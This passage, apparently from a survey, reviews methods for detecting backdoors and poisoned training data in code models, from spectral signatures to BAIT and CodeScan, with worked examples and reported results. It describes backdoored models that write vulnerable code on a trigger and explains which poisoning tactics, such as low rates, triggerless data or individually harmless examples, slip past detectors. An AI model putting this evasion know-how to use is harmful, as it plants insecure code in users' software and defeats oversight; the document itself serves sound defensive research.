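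The auditor has to train a model on the suspect data first, because a model that never learned the trigger is unlikely to represent it prominently. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) presents a method for detecting planted examples in image classifiers' training data, which failed on raw pixels but worked on the vectors from a trained network's later layers. Finding the planted examples and then building a model without them therefore takes two training runs.

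### Spectral signatures

The method of Tran and colleagues finds the direction in which the cloud is most spread out and removes the points furthest along it:

```
1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. For each example x_i, extract a vector r_i from one layer.
3. Subtract the mean vector:        c_i = r_i − mean(r)
4. Find the unit vector v along which the c_i vary most.
5. Score each example:              s_i = (c_i · v)²
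6. Remove the 1.5·ε·n examples with the highest scores and retrain.
```

v is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the c_i. The auditor has to guess an upper limit for the poisoning rate ε, and the factor of 1.5 adds a margin.

They tested this on a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 images per label, adding 250 or 500 planted images to one label. When they added planted cars to the cat images, the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. In the main experiments, the method left at most seven planted images in the data when 500 had been added, and from zero to 57 when 250 had been added. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate was at most one percentage point higher than on a network trained without planted images.

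Image classification suits the method because the auditor can analyse each label separately, and pictures with the same label have a lot in common. Code-writing data has no such labels, so the auditor has to analyse very varied answers together.

### How far apart the points have to be

Suppose the average planted example lies at distance d from the average clean one, and both groups are equally spread out around their own averages. The overall mean lies between the two, much closer to the clean group. The gap adds this much variance along the line joining them:

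```
clean examples:    share 1 − ε,  distance ε·d from the overall mean
planted examples:  share ε,      distance (1 − ε)·d from the overall mean

added variance = (1 − ε)(ε·d)² + ε((1 − ε)·d)² = ε(1 − ε)d²
```

Now suppose the clean data has a variance of 0.5 along this line and 2 along some other direction, perhaps because some programs are longer than others. The method finds the planted examples only if their line has the larger total, so ε(1 − ε)d² must exceed 1.5:

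| Share planted | Smallest d that works | In standard deviations of the clean data along that line |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| 1% | 12.3 | 17 |
| 0.1% | 38.7 | 55 |
| 0.01% | 122 | 173 |

The last column shows that the hard part is finding the right direction. At a poisoning rate of 1% and d = 5, the average planted example is seven standard deviations from the clean average, so an auditor who knew the right direction would spot nearly all of them. But the gap adds only 0.25 to the variance, which is too little for the method to find that direction. It uses the other one instead, in which planted examples look ordinary.

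Tran and colleagues prove a more cautious version of this result. Their guarantee requires d² to be at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. With σ² = 2, the distance d must be at least about 35 when ε is 1% and 11 when ε is 10%. They describe the constant 6 as somewhat arbitrary, but in both calculations the required distance is roughly proportional to 1/√ε.

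This favours an attacker who targets a large dataset, because an attack's success depends mostly on the number of planted examples, while detection by this method depends on their share of the data. A hundred planted examples would have to lie about ten times as far from the clean data in a set of 100,000 as in a set of 1,000 for spectral signatures to find them.

### Using several directions for code

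Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, adapted the method to models that read a function and predict its name. They found that a single direction was often not enough, which they attribute to triggers in code being more complicated than a changed pixel. They instead used the top k directions, usually ten, and scored each example by the length of its projection onto all of them:

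```
s_i = sqrt( (c_i · v_1)² + (c_i · v_2)² + ... + (c_i · v_k)² )
```

In the example above, k = 2 would include the direction along which the planted examples stand out, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. Each extra direction also adds ordinary variation, so a larger k isn't always better.

The results depended heavily on which vectors they used. One choice was the output of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input. The other was the context vectors, which carry information from the encoder to the part that writes the answer. The table gives the share of planted examples that the method removed from a set of Java functions when the attacker wanted the same output every time:

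| Model and vectors | Identical trigger, 1% planted | Varying trigger, 1% planted | Identical trigger, 5% planted | Varying trigger, 5% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model, encoder output | 99.6% | 3.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Sequence model, context vectors | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Syntax-tree model, encoder output | 0% | 0% | 17.6% | 6.0% |
| Syntax-tree model, context vectors | 64.5% | 34.2% | 96.9% | 96.0% |

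On Python functions, the sequence model's encoder output did far better, with recall of at least 99.8% in all eight tests. A real auditor couldn't make this comparison, because calculating recall requires knowing which examples are planted.

High recall also did not always disable the backdoor. In the last cell of the table, the method removed 96% of the planted examples, but the backdoor still worked 31.6% of the time after retraining. The training set had nearly half a million functions, so roughly a thousand planted examples remained.

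### Very small shares, and better settings

*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* tests spectral signatures on two datasets with much lower poisoning rates. One had 8 planted examples out of 10,000, and the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in one of the three models. The other had 20 out of 300,000. Spectral signatures found none of the planted examples in either set. With the variances in the worked example, the planted examples would have needed to be at distances of about 43 and 150 to be detected.

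The test was demanding because the researchers used a single direction and removed only 12 examples in one case and 30 in the other, 1.5 times the number planted. An auditor willing to discard several per cent of the data might have caught some of the planted ones. The researchers also report that the calculation became impractical for 300,000 examples, but this can be avoided by computing the directions from a covariance matrix whose size depends on the length of the vectors rather than the number of examples.

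Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, looked for better settings. Their task was code summarisation, using Python functions. They used three kinds of trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and all nine attacks worked every time when there was no defence. For each attack they tried 28 settings, which varied the number of directions, the model that supplied the vectors, and whether to remove 10% or 15% of the data. They then retrained the model and measured how often the backdoor still worked. Each cell below gives the rate with the usual setting, followed by the best rate they found:

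| Trigger | 1% planted | 5% planted | 10% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical every time | 0% → 0% | 98% → 28% | 100% → 42% |
| Varying at random | 0% → 0% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 99% |
| Adapted to the surrounding code | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 39% → 14% |

Le and colleagues conclude that other settings worked better than the usual one in six of the nine cases, cutting the success rate by an average of 41.67 percentage points. Their table shows an improvement in only five. The sixth case already had a success rate of zero, and without it the average cut is 50 points.

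The researchers chose these best settings after testing each retrained model with the trigger, so the results are an upper limit on what tuning can achieve. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test, and most settings failed. After the defence, the attack's average success rate was 78% with 10% of the data removed and 67% with 15% removed.

Checking more directions could help an auditor who has to choose settings blindly. At a poisoning rate of 1%, settings with ten or more directions cut the attack's average success rate to 10.8%, whereas those with three or fewer left it at 97.8%. This is because a small planted group adds little variance, so its direction ranks low and a short list misses it. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but the differences were well within the margin of error.

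The defence worked best at the lowest poisoning rate. All 28 settings removed at least 10% of the data, so at a poisoning rate of 1% they could discard many clean examples for each planted one. At a rate of 10%, even a recall of 95% would leave planted examples equal to about 0.5% of the original data, enough to create a backdoor in a large dataset. This fits another finding, that recall was a poor predictor of whether the backdoor survived. The share of planted examples in the remaining data was a much better predictor, but an auditor can't measure either figure.

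The auditor needs some idea of the poisoning rate to choose the number of directions. Le and colleagues suggest looking for unusually good test scores. When 10% of both the training and test data was planted, the model's score for matching reference summaries rose from 17.69 to about 26. However, every planted example had the same summary, which is easy for a model to repeat. Vulnerable code that fits each request would probably not raise the score this way.

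With vectors from CodeBERT, an older code model, the planted examples that the method missed were longer and more complex programs than the ones it caught, but with vectors from CodeT5 they were shorter and simpler. Ordinary features of a program therefore seem to affect its score, as the worked example assumes.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use the same kind of vectors but divide them into groups. They train a classifier on the suspect data and record the activity of its last hidden layer for each example. For each label, they compress the vectors to a few dimensions and split them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

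K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the auditor needs a further check. One option is to compare the clusters' sizes. In experiments with images and film reviews, Chen and colleagues found that clean data split roughly in half, while more than 99% of planted examples usually fell into a smaller cluster of their own. Another check measures how well two clusters fit the data. The check that takes the most computation is to retrain the model without a suspicious cluster and test whether the new model's predictions for the removed examples match their labels.

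This method also works poorly when the planted group is small. K-means picks the split that removes the most variance. Separating planted examples from clean ones removes ε(1 − ε)d², while cutting a bell-shaped cloud with variance 2 through the middle removes 2 × 2/π, or about 1.27. If compression preserves the distances, k-means separates out the planted group only when d exceeds about 11.3 at a poisoning rate of 1%, or 3.8 at 10%. These thresholds are close to those for spectral signatures. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* cites an earlier experiment in which activation clustering caught less than 1.24% of planted examples at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

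Both methods assume that planted examples share a feature inside the model. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence that includes spectral signatures, explicitly assumes that the trigger gives all the poisoned examples one consistent feature. Poisoning without a trigger removes the most obvious source of such a feature.

### Poisoning without a trigger

Improta, whose Semgrep results appear in the previous section, also tested both statistical methods on triggerless poisoning. The full dataset had 1,610 requests, each paired with Python code, and the planted examples kept their original requests. Improta fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5+ (220 million parameters) and AST-T5 (226 million parameters) on sets with 0% to 20% planted examples. CodeBERT wrote poor code, and the other two models did much better.

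The published figures imply that spectral signatures flagged about 120 of the 1,200 training examples in nearly every run. Flagging 120 at random would catch about 10% of the planted ones, which gives a baseline for the recall figures:

| Planted examples | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | AST-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (5%) | 10% | 28% | 8% |
| 120 (10%) | 5% | 21% | 8% |
| 180 (15%) | 5% | 25% | 6% |
| 240 (20%) | 2% | 25% | 12% |

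The method clearly beat chance only with CodeT5+. With CodeBERT, it usually did worse than chance, so the examples it flagged must have been unusual in some other way.

Spectral signatures were likely to fail in this test because Improta took the vectors from the encoder, which reads the request but not the answer. Two examples with the same request would get the same vector even if one answer was secure and the other vulnerable. Planted examples could stand out only if they involved unusual kinds of task. The result is good evidence against this use of spectral signatures, but vulnerable answers may still be distinguishable in vectors that also cover the code.

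Activation clustering did little better. Improta measured it with the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged examples that are actually poisoned and equals 1 for a perfect detector. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the best scores were 0.34 for CodeT5+ and 0.40 for AST-T5, while flagging every example would score 0.33. On clean data, the accuracy of different versions ranged from 39% to 99%, so the worst one wrongly flagged 61% of the examples. The relative-size check would have prevented that error, since a cluster with 61% of the data can't be the smaller one.

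### Code that looks unnatural

A third approach uses a simple language model trained on clean programs to look for a trigger in the text of the code. Human-written code is repetitive, so such a model usually predicts the next token fairly well, but it may predict the tokens of an inserted trigger poorly.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, built a detector called KillBadCode on this idea. Their language model predicts each token from the three before it, and about 2,000 clean snippets are enough to train it. The detector deletes each token of each suspect snippet in turn and measures whether the rest becomes more predictable. It then adds up the improvements for each distinct token t across the whole dataset:

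```
score(t) = Σ over occurrences of t of max(0, H(s) − H(s without t))
```

H(s) is the cross-entropy for snippet s, which measures how poorly the model predicts the snippet's tokens on average. The detector treats the ten highest-scoring tokens as parts of a trigger and removes every example that contains any of them.

The scores have to be added up across snippets because, in a single snippet, an ordinary but rare token can be more surprising to the model than the trigger. ONION, an older detector that judges each snippet separately, had an average recall of about 25% on one of the tasks and wrongly flagged 69% of clean examples. When Sun and colleagues measured surprise with CodeLlama instead of the simple model, the false positive rate in one test rose from 3.81% to 92.87%. They suggest that a larger model uses the wider context, which makes an inserted trigger less surprising.

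KillBadCode caught every planted example in all 20 tests, which covered five kinds of poisoning in each of four tasks, with 1% of the examples planted. The reported average false positive rate is 8.30%, although the 20 individual rates in the paper's table average 6.8% and range from 0.53% to 23.43%. The two older methods were run on the same data, with vectors from CodeBERT. Spectral signatures caught between 0% and 48% of the planted examples, and activation clustering caught between 0% and nearly 100%, with many false alarms.

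Their precision figures, the share of alarms that are correct, are misleading for a real audit. In one test they report a precision of 96% with a false positive rate of 3.81%, which would be about right if half the examples were planted. But 1% of that training set is about 219 planted examples, and 3.81% of the rest is about 824 false alarms, which gives a precision of 21%. A developer may not mind the false alarms, since discarding a few per cent of the data had almost no effect on the models' performance.

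A more serious limit is that the detector searches for triggers only in code, so it can't find one in a comment or a request, which is where the *Sleeper Agents* data puts the year. That data would be a hard case even if the detector read requests, because a year is ordinary text and vulnerable code like page B is ordinary code. Sun and colleagues also didn't test poisoning rates below 1%. Because the score is a sum, a few dozen triggers in a very large dataset may score lower than a common token that is slightly surprising each time. When attackers knew about the detector and tried to avoid it, average recall fell to about 95%.

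### Models that write code today

Most of these experiments used encoder-based models with a few hundred million parameters or fewer, on tasks such as describing, classifying or searching for code. Current coding assistants are mostly decoder-only models, which use the same layers to read a request and write the answer. Improta says the two vector-based methods apply only to models with a separate encoder, but every layer of a decoder also produces vectors that could be tested. An auditor would have to choose which layer and which position in the text to use, and Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's results show that such a choice can matter a lot.

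The trigger caused a consistent shift inside Zeng and colleagues' Mistral model, which is some reason to expect that planted examples leave a mark detectors could use, though the researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it. No published work appears to have tested these detectors on the training data of a current decoder-only model that writes code from requests. Sun and colleagues trained StarCoder-1B, a small decoder-only model, on data that KillBadCode had cleaned, and the backdoor was gone. But KillBadCode did not use StarCoder to detect the planted examples, and StarCoder's task was to classify code as vulnerable or not.

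The closest test is a small experiment by Le and colleagues with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, again on code summarisation and with 1% of the examples planted. They compared ten directions with 50:

| Trigger | Backdoor success after removal, 10 directions | 50 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Identical every time | 100% | 100% |
| Varying at random | 100% | 50% |
| Adapted to the surrounding code | 25% | 12.5% |

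The improvements may be noise. All the rates are multiples of one eighth, which suggests very few test prompts, and the two settings left almost exactly the same share of planted examples in the data.

The detector worked fairly well. For the trigger that varied at random, it reduced planted examples from 1% of the data to about 0.043%, removing about 96% of them. It also removed more than 90% of the examples with the identical trigger, but that trigger still worked every time. In a set of 400,000 examples with 1% planted, removing 96% of the planted examples would leave 160.

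## Is it enough to judge training examples one at a time?

Scanners and LLM auditors usually judge each training example separately. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, call this pointwise detection. The argument against relying on it goes like this:

1. A backdoor is a relation between a trigger and a kind of answer, which the model learns from many examples together.
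2. A filter that judges one example at a time has only one side of that relation to go on, either an unsafe answer with the trigger or a secure answer without it.
3. A harmful dataset can therefore consist entirely of examples that are unobjectionable on their own.

This argument applies to planted code, except for its conclusion. In the earlier set of 5,000 requests to render a template, a planted example pairs a prompt containing the trigger with code like page B. An auditor who sees only that example can't tell which word in the prompt is the trigger, or that there is one. The auditor can learn this only by comparing the 100 unsafe answers with the 4,900 secure ones.

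A filter can remove a backdoor without recognising it, because the unsafe answer usually contains a flaw that a scanner could find by checking that example alone. For most planted code, checking examples one at a time fails because scanners miss flaws that are present in the individual examples.

The conclusion is more plausible when a flaw depends on several pieces of code. For example, a scanner could correctly pass the `greeting` function shown earlier. Davies and colleagues note that a large codebase can also fail because of many subtle weaknesses that matter only in combination.

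### Datasets with no bad examples

Davies and colleagues showed that judging examples one at a time is not enough to prevent at least some kinds of harm. They fine-tuned OpenAI models on exchanges that each looked ordinary and harmless. GPT-4o then correctly answered 98.4% of held-out multiple-choice questions on a forbidden topic. With two monitors checking the model's exchanges one at a time, it still scored between 82% and 97%, depending on the version of the attack.

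The result doesn't apply directly to insecure code. In that experiment the attacker is also the user and knows how to interpret an innocent-looking answer. A victim of planted code doesn't look for a hidden meaning, so the flaw has to be in the code the model writes. The obvious way to teach a model to write such code is to train it on answers that contain the flaw.

Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output on unrelated subjects, might offer another way. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a modified form of it to plant hidden preferences that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including filters given an exact description of the attack. They planted sentiments, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, rather than vulnerable code, and they list coding quality among the objectives they did not test.

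Their main datasets were also entirely poisoned, and the attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, not their number. That would make the attack harder for someone who contributes only a small part of a large dataset. But some of the failed defences compared examples across the dataset, so doing this doesn't guarantee detection.

Two other experiments come closer to backdoored code. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then had it generate number sequences. A second copy of the same base model, trained on those sequences, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. The second model learned from the first model's probabilities for each token, which a text-only dataset doesn't include. Training on text alone took 4.5 million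 sequences instead of 90,000.

The other experiment used code as the training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a liking for cats passed from one model to another through the code, even after the researchers had filtered out visible references to it. No published experiment appears to have taught a model to write vulnerable code from data that contains none.

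Judging single examples can also work better than these results suggest. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt the datasets of Davies and colleagues with harmless questions and described the scheme to GPT-5, which then removed all 1,035 doctored examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. Auditors won't normally have such a description, but they may not need one to become suspicious. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 rated training examples by how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was planted, five of the seven examples with the highest rating were planted. When 3.1% was planted, one of the three with the highest rating was. These counts are tiny and the data was not code, but finding a single planted example can be enough to start an investigation.

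### Searching with a clue

There is direct evidence on planted vulnerable code for the case where an auditor already has an example of the harm. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, hid planted examples, usually 20, among 80,000 clean Python files. Their method starts from one unsafe completion that a user has reported:

- A language model writes a structured description of the flaw.
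- A search tool finds the 500 training files with the most similar code.
- The language model checks each of the 500 separately for the same unsafe behaviour.

The method missed at most 3% of the planted examples in each of 24 tests, which covered three types of flaw, including page B's. After the researchers removed the files it identified, the backdoors worked at most 3% of the time. CodeQL and a language model without the clue both did poorly. The method's last step judges files one at a time, so its advantage comes from knowing what to look for. *AI Integrity* (2026) similarly describes searching for data that teaches particular dangerous behaviours as easier than filtering out poisoned data in general.

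In one test on page B's flaw, the method also flagged 40 clean files, so only about a third of the flagged files were planted. A developer could discard all the flagged files with little loss. Getting the clue is harder, because a user has to encounter the trigger, notice the flaw and report it honestly, perhaps after the code has already done harm.

### An auditor that reads the whole dataset

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 search for evidence of adversarial fine-tuning itself. The agent could read training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, and query the model as it was before and after fine-tuning. They ran 20 audits on each of eight harmful datasets and five harmless ones. One of the harmful datasets was the backdoored insecure code of Betley and colleagues.

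Whether a training example is "harmless on its own" depends on the filter. Egler and colleagues chose harmful datasets whose examples would each pass content moderation, which screens for things like violence or illegal advice. Insecure code can pass that kind of moderation and still fail a security scan.

With all its tools, the agent detected the harmful datasets in 56.2% of audits at a false positive rate of 1%, or one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless data. Detection fell to 6.2% when no false alarms were allowed, so the 56.2% figure depends heavily on a single audit. Some false alarms came from insecure code written for teaching, which does contain real flaws. The summary was useful for finding a small amount of harmful data in an otherwise benign set. Newer models would probably do better at all of this.

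### Testing for an association

An auditor can also compare examples with a simple statistical test. He, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this for text classifiers in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*. They measured how strongly each word or grammatical pattern in the training inputs correlated with a particular label, then removed the examples containing the most strongly correlated ones. Code has no such labels, but a scanner can provide them by marking each answer as flagged or not flagged.

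Suppose a feature, such as a word, occurs in n prompts, and the scanner flags k of their answers. If it flags a share r of all answers, the probability of at least k flags by chance is:

```
p = Σ from j = k to n of C(n, j) · r^j · (1 − r)^(n − j)
```

As an illustration, take 50,000 features and a scanner that flags 5% of answers. With the usual significance threshold of one in 20, chance alone could make up to 2,500 features look suspicious. A threshold of one in a million reduces the expected number to at most 0.05:

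| Prompts with the feature | Answers flagged | Chance of this many or more, per million | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6.25 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 10 | 4 | 1,030 | No |
| 10 | 7 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 10 | 9 | Under 0.0001 | Yes |
| 25 | 10 | 0.16 | Yes |

Suppose ten planted examples contain a trigger that occurs nowhere else. If a scanner catches four of them, the trigger has p ≈ 0.001, which is unremarkable among 50,000 features. If it catches nine, the trigger stands out clearly, and the auditor can then find the tenth example by searching all the prompts for the trigger.

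The test adds little in either case, because the better scanner missed only one planted example and the test doesn't help the worse one. The test is more useful against a larger attack. If the scanner catches 40 of 100 planted examples, the association is very strong, and the auditor can use the trigger to find the other 60.

Unlike spectral signatures, this test works nearly as well when the planted examples are a smaller share of the data. Prompts without the trigger affect only the overall 5% flag rate, so ten planted examples give nearly the same result among 10,000 examples as among a million. False alarms weaken the test. If the scanner flagged 14% of all answers, as in the earlier worked example, a feature would need eight flagged answers out of eight to pass the threshold.

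He and colleagues ran the test on data with reliable labels. In one set of 100,000 examples with 1% planted, testing individual words missed 0.4% of the planted examples, while activation clustering missed 99.3%. Filtering with the word test cut the attack success rate from 87.1% to 4.4%, but it also discarded 20.6% of the clean data. In a set of news articles with 20% planted, however, the combined word and grammar tests missed 7.2% of the planted examples, or roughly 1,500, and the attack still worked 99.5% of the time.

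### Triggers that are not on the list

The test can find only associations with features the auditor has listed. A list of single words could include the year in the *Sleeper Agents* prompts. But a rule that covers a range of dates, or a topic people can describe in many ways, may be spread over so many words that none passes the threshold.

Testing features one at a time can also miss a trigger that combines several. Suppose a trigger consists of two ordinary words that each also appear in 1,000 clean prompts. Nine extra flagged answers would be hard to notice among the 50 or so that the scanner flags for each word anyway. Testing every pair of 50,000 features requires about 1.25 billion tests. To keep the same expected number of false alarms, the auditor would need a threshold of about four in 100 billion, which eight flagged answers out of eight would just pass. Testing pairs is therefore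 statistically manageable, but each additional element multiplies the number of tests.

A richer list can cover topics and styles. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used about 61,500 labelled features from inside a language model, each responding to a recognisable concept. They hid ten texts with odd pairings, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their method found the pairings, while a language model that read the texts directly found them inconsistently when the order of the texts changed.

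The same method found a real association in a sample of 10,000 examples from the fine-tuning data of Tulu-3, an open model. Answers to certain maths prompts tended to include the phrase "I hope it is correct", because of a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote them. Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase too, even on some coding questions. The method found this association without a phrase or type of prompt being specified in advance, which is close to what an auditor of code needs. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses interpretability similarly to predict, before training, what a set of preferred and rejected answers would teach. The results still depend on which concepts the features cover, and neither work tests planted insecure code.

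### Harmless features that go with insecure code

A significant association can arise without an attacker, because some tasks are harder to do securely. If 200 prompts mention Flask and the scanner flags 15% of their answers instead of 5%, the probability of this happening by chance is about 0.09 in a million. The word "Flask" would pass the threshold more easily than a trigger with five flagged answers out of five. Copied code can also cause false positives, because the test assumes that examples are independent. One programmer's mistake, copied into several projects along with an unusual variable name, could look like a planted trigger.

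Comparing only requests for similar tasks would remove some of these false leads, but no test can remove all of them without further assumptions. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nothing in general distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature of the data. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can change an image classifier's answer to "tennis ball" even though nobody tampered with its training data. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model. This is reasonable for an attack that works well, but an auditor can't be sure it holds for a particular dataset.

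Harmless associations can also make a model easier to manipulate. *Securing Code Understanding* applied the same kind of test to the training data of code models and found naturally biased tokens that worked as triggers. Their success rate against a model that detects defects in code stayed around 40% under several fine-tuning settings. In code search and summarisation, removing a strongly biased token reduced the triggering effect much more than removing other tokens.

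## Can a finished model be tested for a backdoor without its training data?

Someone who downloads a model or pays for access to one usually can't audit its training data. They can only run the model and, if they have the weights, examine its internals. Several methods can find backdoors under these limits when the tester knows roughly what harm to look for. The evidence that they work is stronger for backdoors that produce one fixed sentence than for those that produce insecure code.

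### Why an ordinary benchmark misses the backdoor

A security benchmark gives a model a fixed list of coding tasks and counts the flaws in its answers. If no prompt contains the trigger, the score measures only how often the model writes unsafe code without the trigger, which the attacker wants to keep low. Adding more tasks helps very little. If a trigger occurs naturally in one request out of 10,000, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of including it, and one extra flaw in 1,000 answers would look like an ordinary mistake.

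Tests of general ability are not much better at revealing backdoors. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred models with backdoors that switched off refusals or changed the sentiment of answers. On three standard tests, the models scored about the same on average as models fine-tuned without planted data. On a fourth, which measures truthfulness, the change ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points, but a tester would need a clean version of the same model to notice it.

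A carelessly made backdoor can still show up. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, fine-tuned two small models on the *Sleeper Agents* code data, in which every prompt gives one of two years. When they left out the year altogether, 41% of one model's answers and 70% of the other's contained vulnerabilities. The training data had no prompts without a year, so nothing in it taught the models to write secure code in that case. The researchers then removed the year from the secure examples and retrained. The rate without the trigger fell to about 15% in one model and 10% in the other, while the rate with it was around 90% in both. (They list 85.8% without the trigger for one of the six training runs. This is probably a misprint, since they also report a phrase that at least doubled that model's rate.)

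### Searching for the planted answer

A tester could try to find the trigger by brute force, but a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has more than 10²² possible five-token phrases. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the planted answer instead, a method known as target inversion. The method relies on a language model choosing each token partly based on the tokens it has already written. The model needs the trigger to start the planted answer, but when given the first token, it tends to complete the rest even without the trigger.

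Suppose a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples contains 1,000 planted ones with identical answers, and ten clean answers begin with the same token. After that token, the training data continues with the planted text 1,000 times and with something else ten times. Using the trigger to tell the two cases apart would barely lower the model's loss.

Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on Q(t), the average probability of the planted answer's token t given its earlier tokens, whatever the prompt:

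```
Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ]
```

Here ε is the poisoning rate, m is the answer's length in tokens and |V| is the vocabulary size. The model's average probability for the whole training answer is α on planted examples and β on clean ones. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound is still about 0.78 at the last token. The proof makes simplifying assumptions, and measured values sometimes fall below the bound.

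BAIT turns this into a test:

1. Append one token from the vocabulary to each of 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and add the most probable token to all of them.
3. Repeat for up to 20 tokens, but give up if the probabilities are spread too widely.
4. Average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. If the result, called the Q-score, is above 0.9 for any starting token, report a backdoor.

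Averages over only 20 prompts can be misleading. In one model, the planted answer began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We" the estimated probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". In such uncertain cases, BAIT tries the top five candidates and looks one token further ahead. The probability of "kidnapped" after "We have" was 0.99, so BAIT correctly chose "have".

Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 models. It had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A scan took about 13 minutes on average, though larger vocabularies take longer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report a related finding that backdoored models produce planted text with abnormally high and consistent confidence. BAIT did less well in tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues,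 who developed a competing scanner. It detected 43%, 77% and 92% of the backdoors in three families of models that they had trained to repeat a fixed sentence.

### Why the test fails on code

BAIT's main assumption is that the planted answer is the same for every request, but planted code can vary. A backdoored model may choose a different filename or variable name for each program, which spreads the probability over many tokens even though the flaw is the same. Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the planted flaw in only 36 of 84 attacked models.

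Harmless code can also be very predictable. If a line starts with `month`, a code model may list January, February and March in order on every prompt, with the same high confidence that BAIT uses to detect backdoors. BAIT wrongly flagged 19 of the 27 clean models that Yan and colleagues tested (70.37%).

### How CodeScan works

Yan and colleagues designed CodeScan to compare the structure of code instead of its exact tokens. The tester first chooses a type of flaw and collects 20 clean prompts for it. Each prompt is a piece of code that stops just before the security-relevant part. For page B's flaw, it would stop where the function is about to render a template. The scan then works as follows:

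1. Append one vocabulary token to all 20 prompts and let the model write up to 60 more tokens for each.
2. Convert each line of the output into a syntax tree, with placeholders for names, constants and arguments.
3. Starting with the first line, group the outputs whose trees match.
4. If one or two groups dominate, keep them and compare their next lines. Otherwise, stop and save the code up to that point.
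5. Build one typical snippet from each saved group, using a majority vote for details such as arguments.
6. Ask an LLM auditor whether the snippet contains the chosen flaw. If it does, report the model as poisoned. If not, try the next token.

The placeholders make these two lines count as the same:

```
source = open("index.html").read()    →    VAR = open(ARG).read()
source = open(page_path).read()       →    VAR = open(ARG).read()
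```

In step 4, CodeScan keeps only the largest group if it has more than five outputs and is at least twice the size of the second largest. If there is no such group, CodeScan calculates the entropy, which measures how evenly the outputs are spread over the groups. Suppose the 20 outputs fall into groups of 9, 7, 2, 1 and 1:

```
shares      = 0.45, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05
H           = − Σ p·log2(p) = 0.518 + 0.530 + 0.332 + 0.216 + 0.216 = 1.81
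maximum     = log2(5) = 2.32
H / maximum = 0.78
```

The threshold is 0.85, so CodeScan keeps the two largest groups and goes on to the next line. If the groups were 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3, the ratio would be 0.99 and the search from this token would end. If they were 14, 3, 2 and 1, CodeScan would keep only the largest.

The auditor is necessary because secure code can also be consistent. For example, a clean model might write a call to `render_template` after the token `return` for all 20 prompts.

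### What CodeScan found

Yan and colleagues tested 117 models. Of these, 111 had about 7 billion parameters (84 attacked and 27 clean), and the other six were larger backdoored models. Half of the 84 attacks used a trigger. CodeScan can find attacks with or without one because it never needs the trigger. The planted flaws were page B's cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks, and programs that accept connections on every network interface.

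CodeScan flagged all 84 attacked models, for a reported recall of 1.0, and its F1 score averaged about 0.98 across the three flaws. In three of the 84 models, the code it recovered was not the planted flaw. The researchers count these cases against precision, not recall. If only correct recoveries count, CodeScan succeeded on 81 of 84 models (96%). It also flagged all six larger models.

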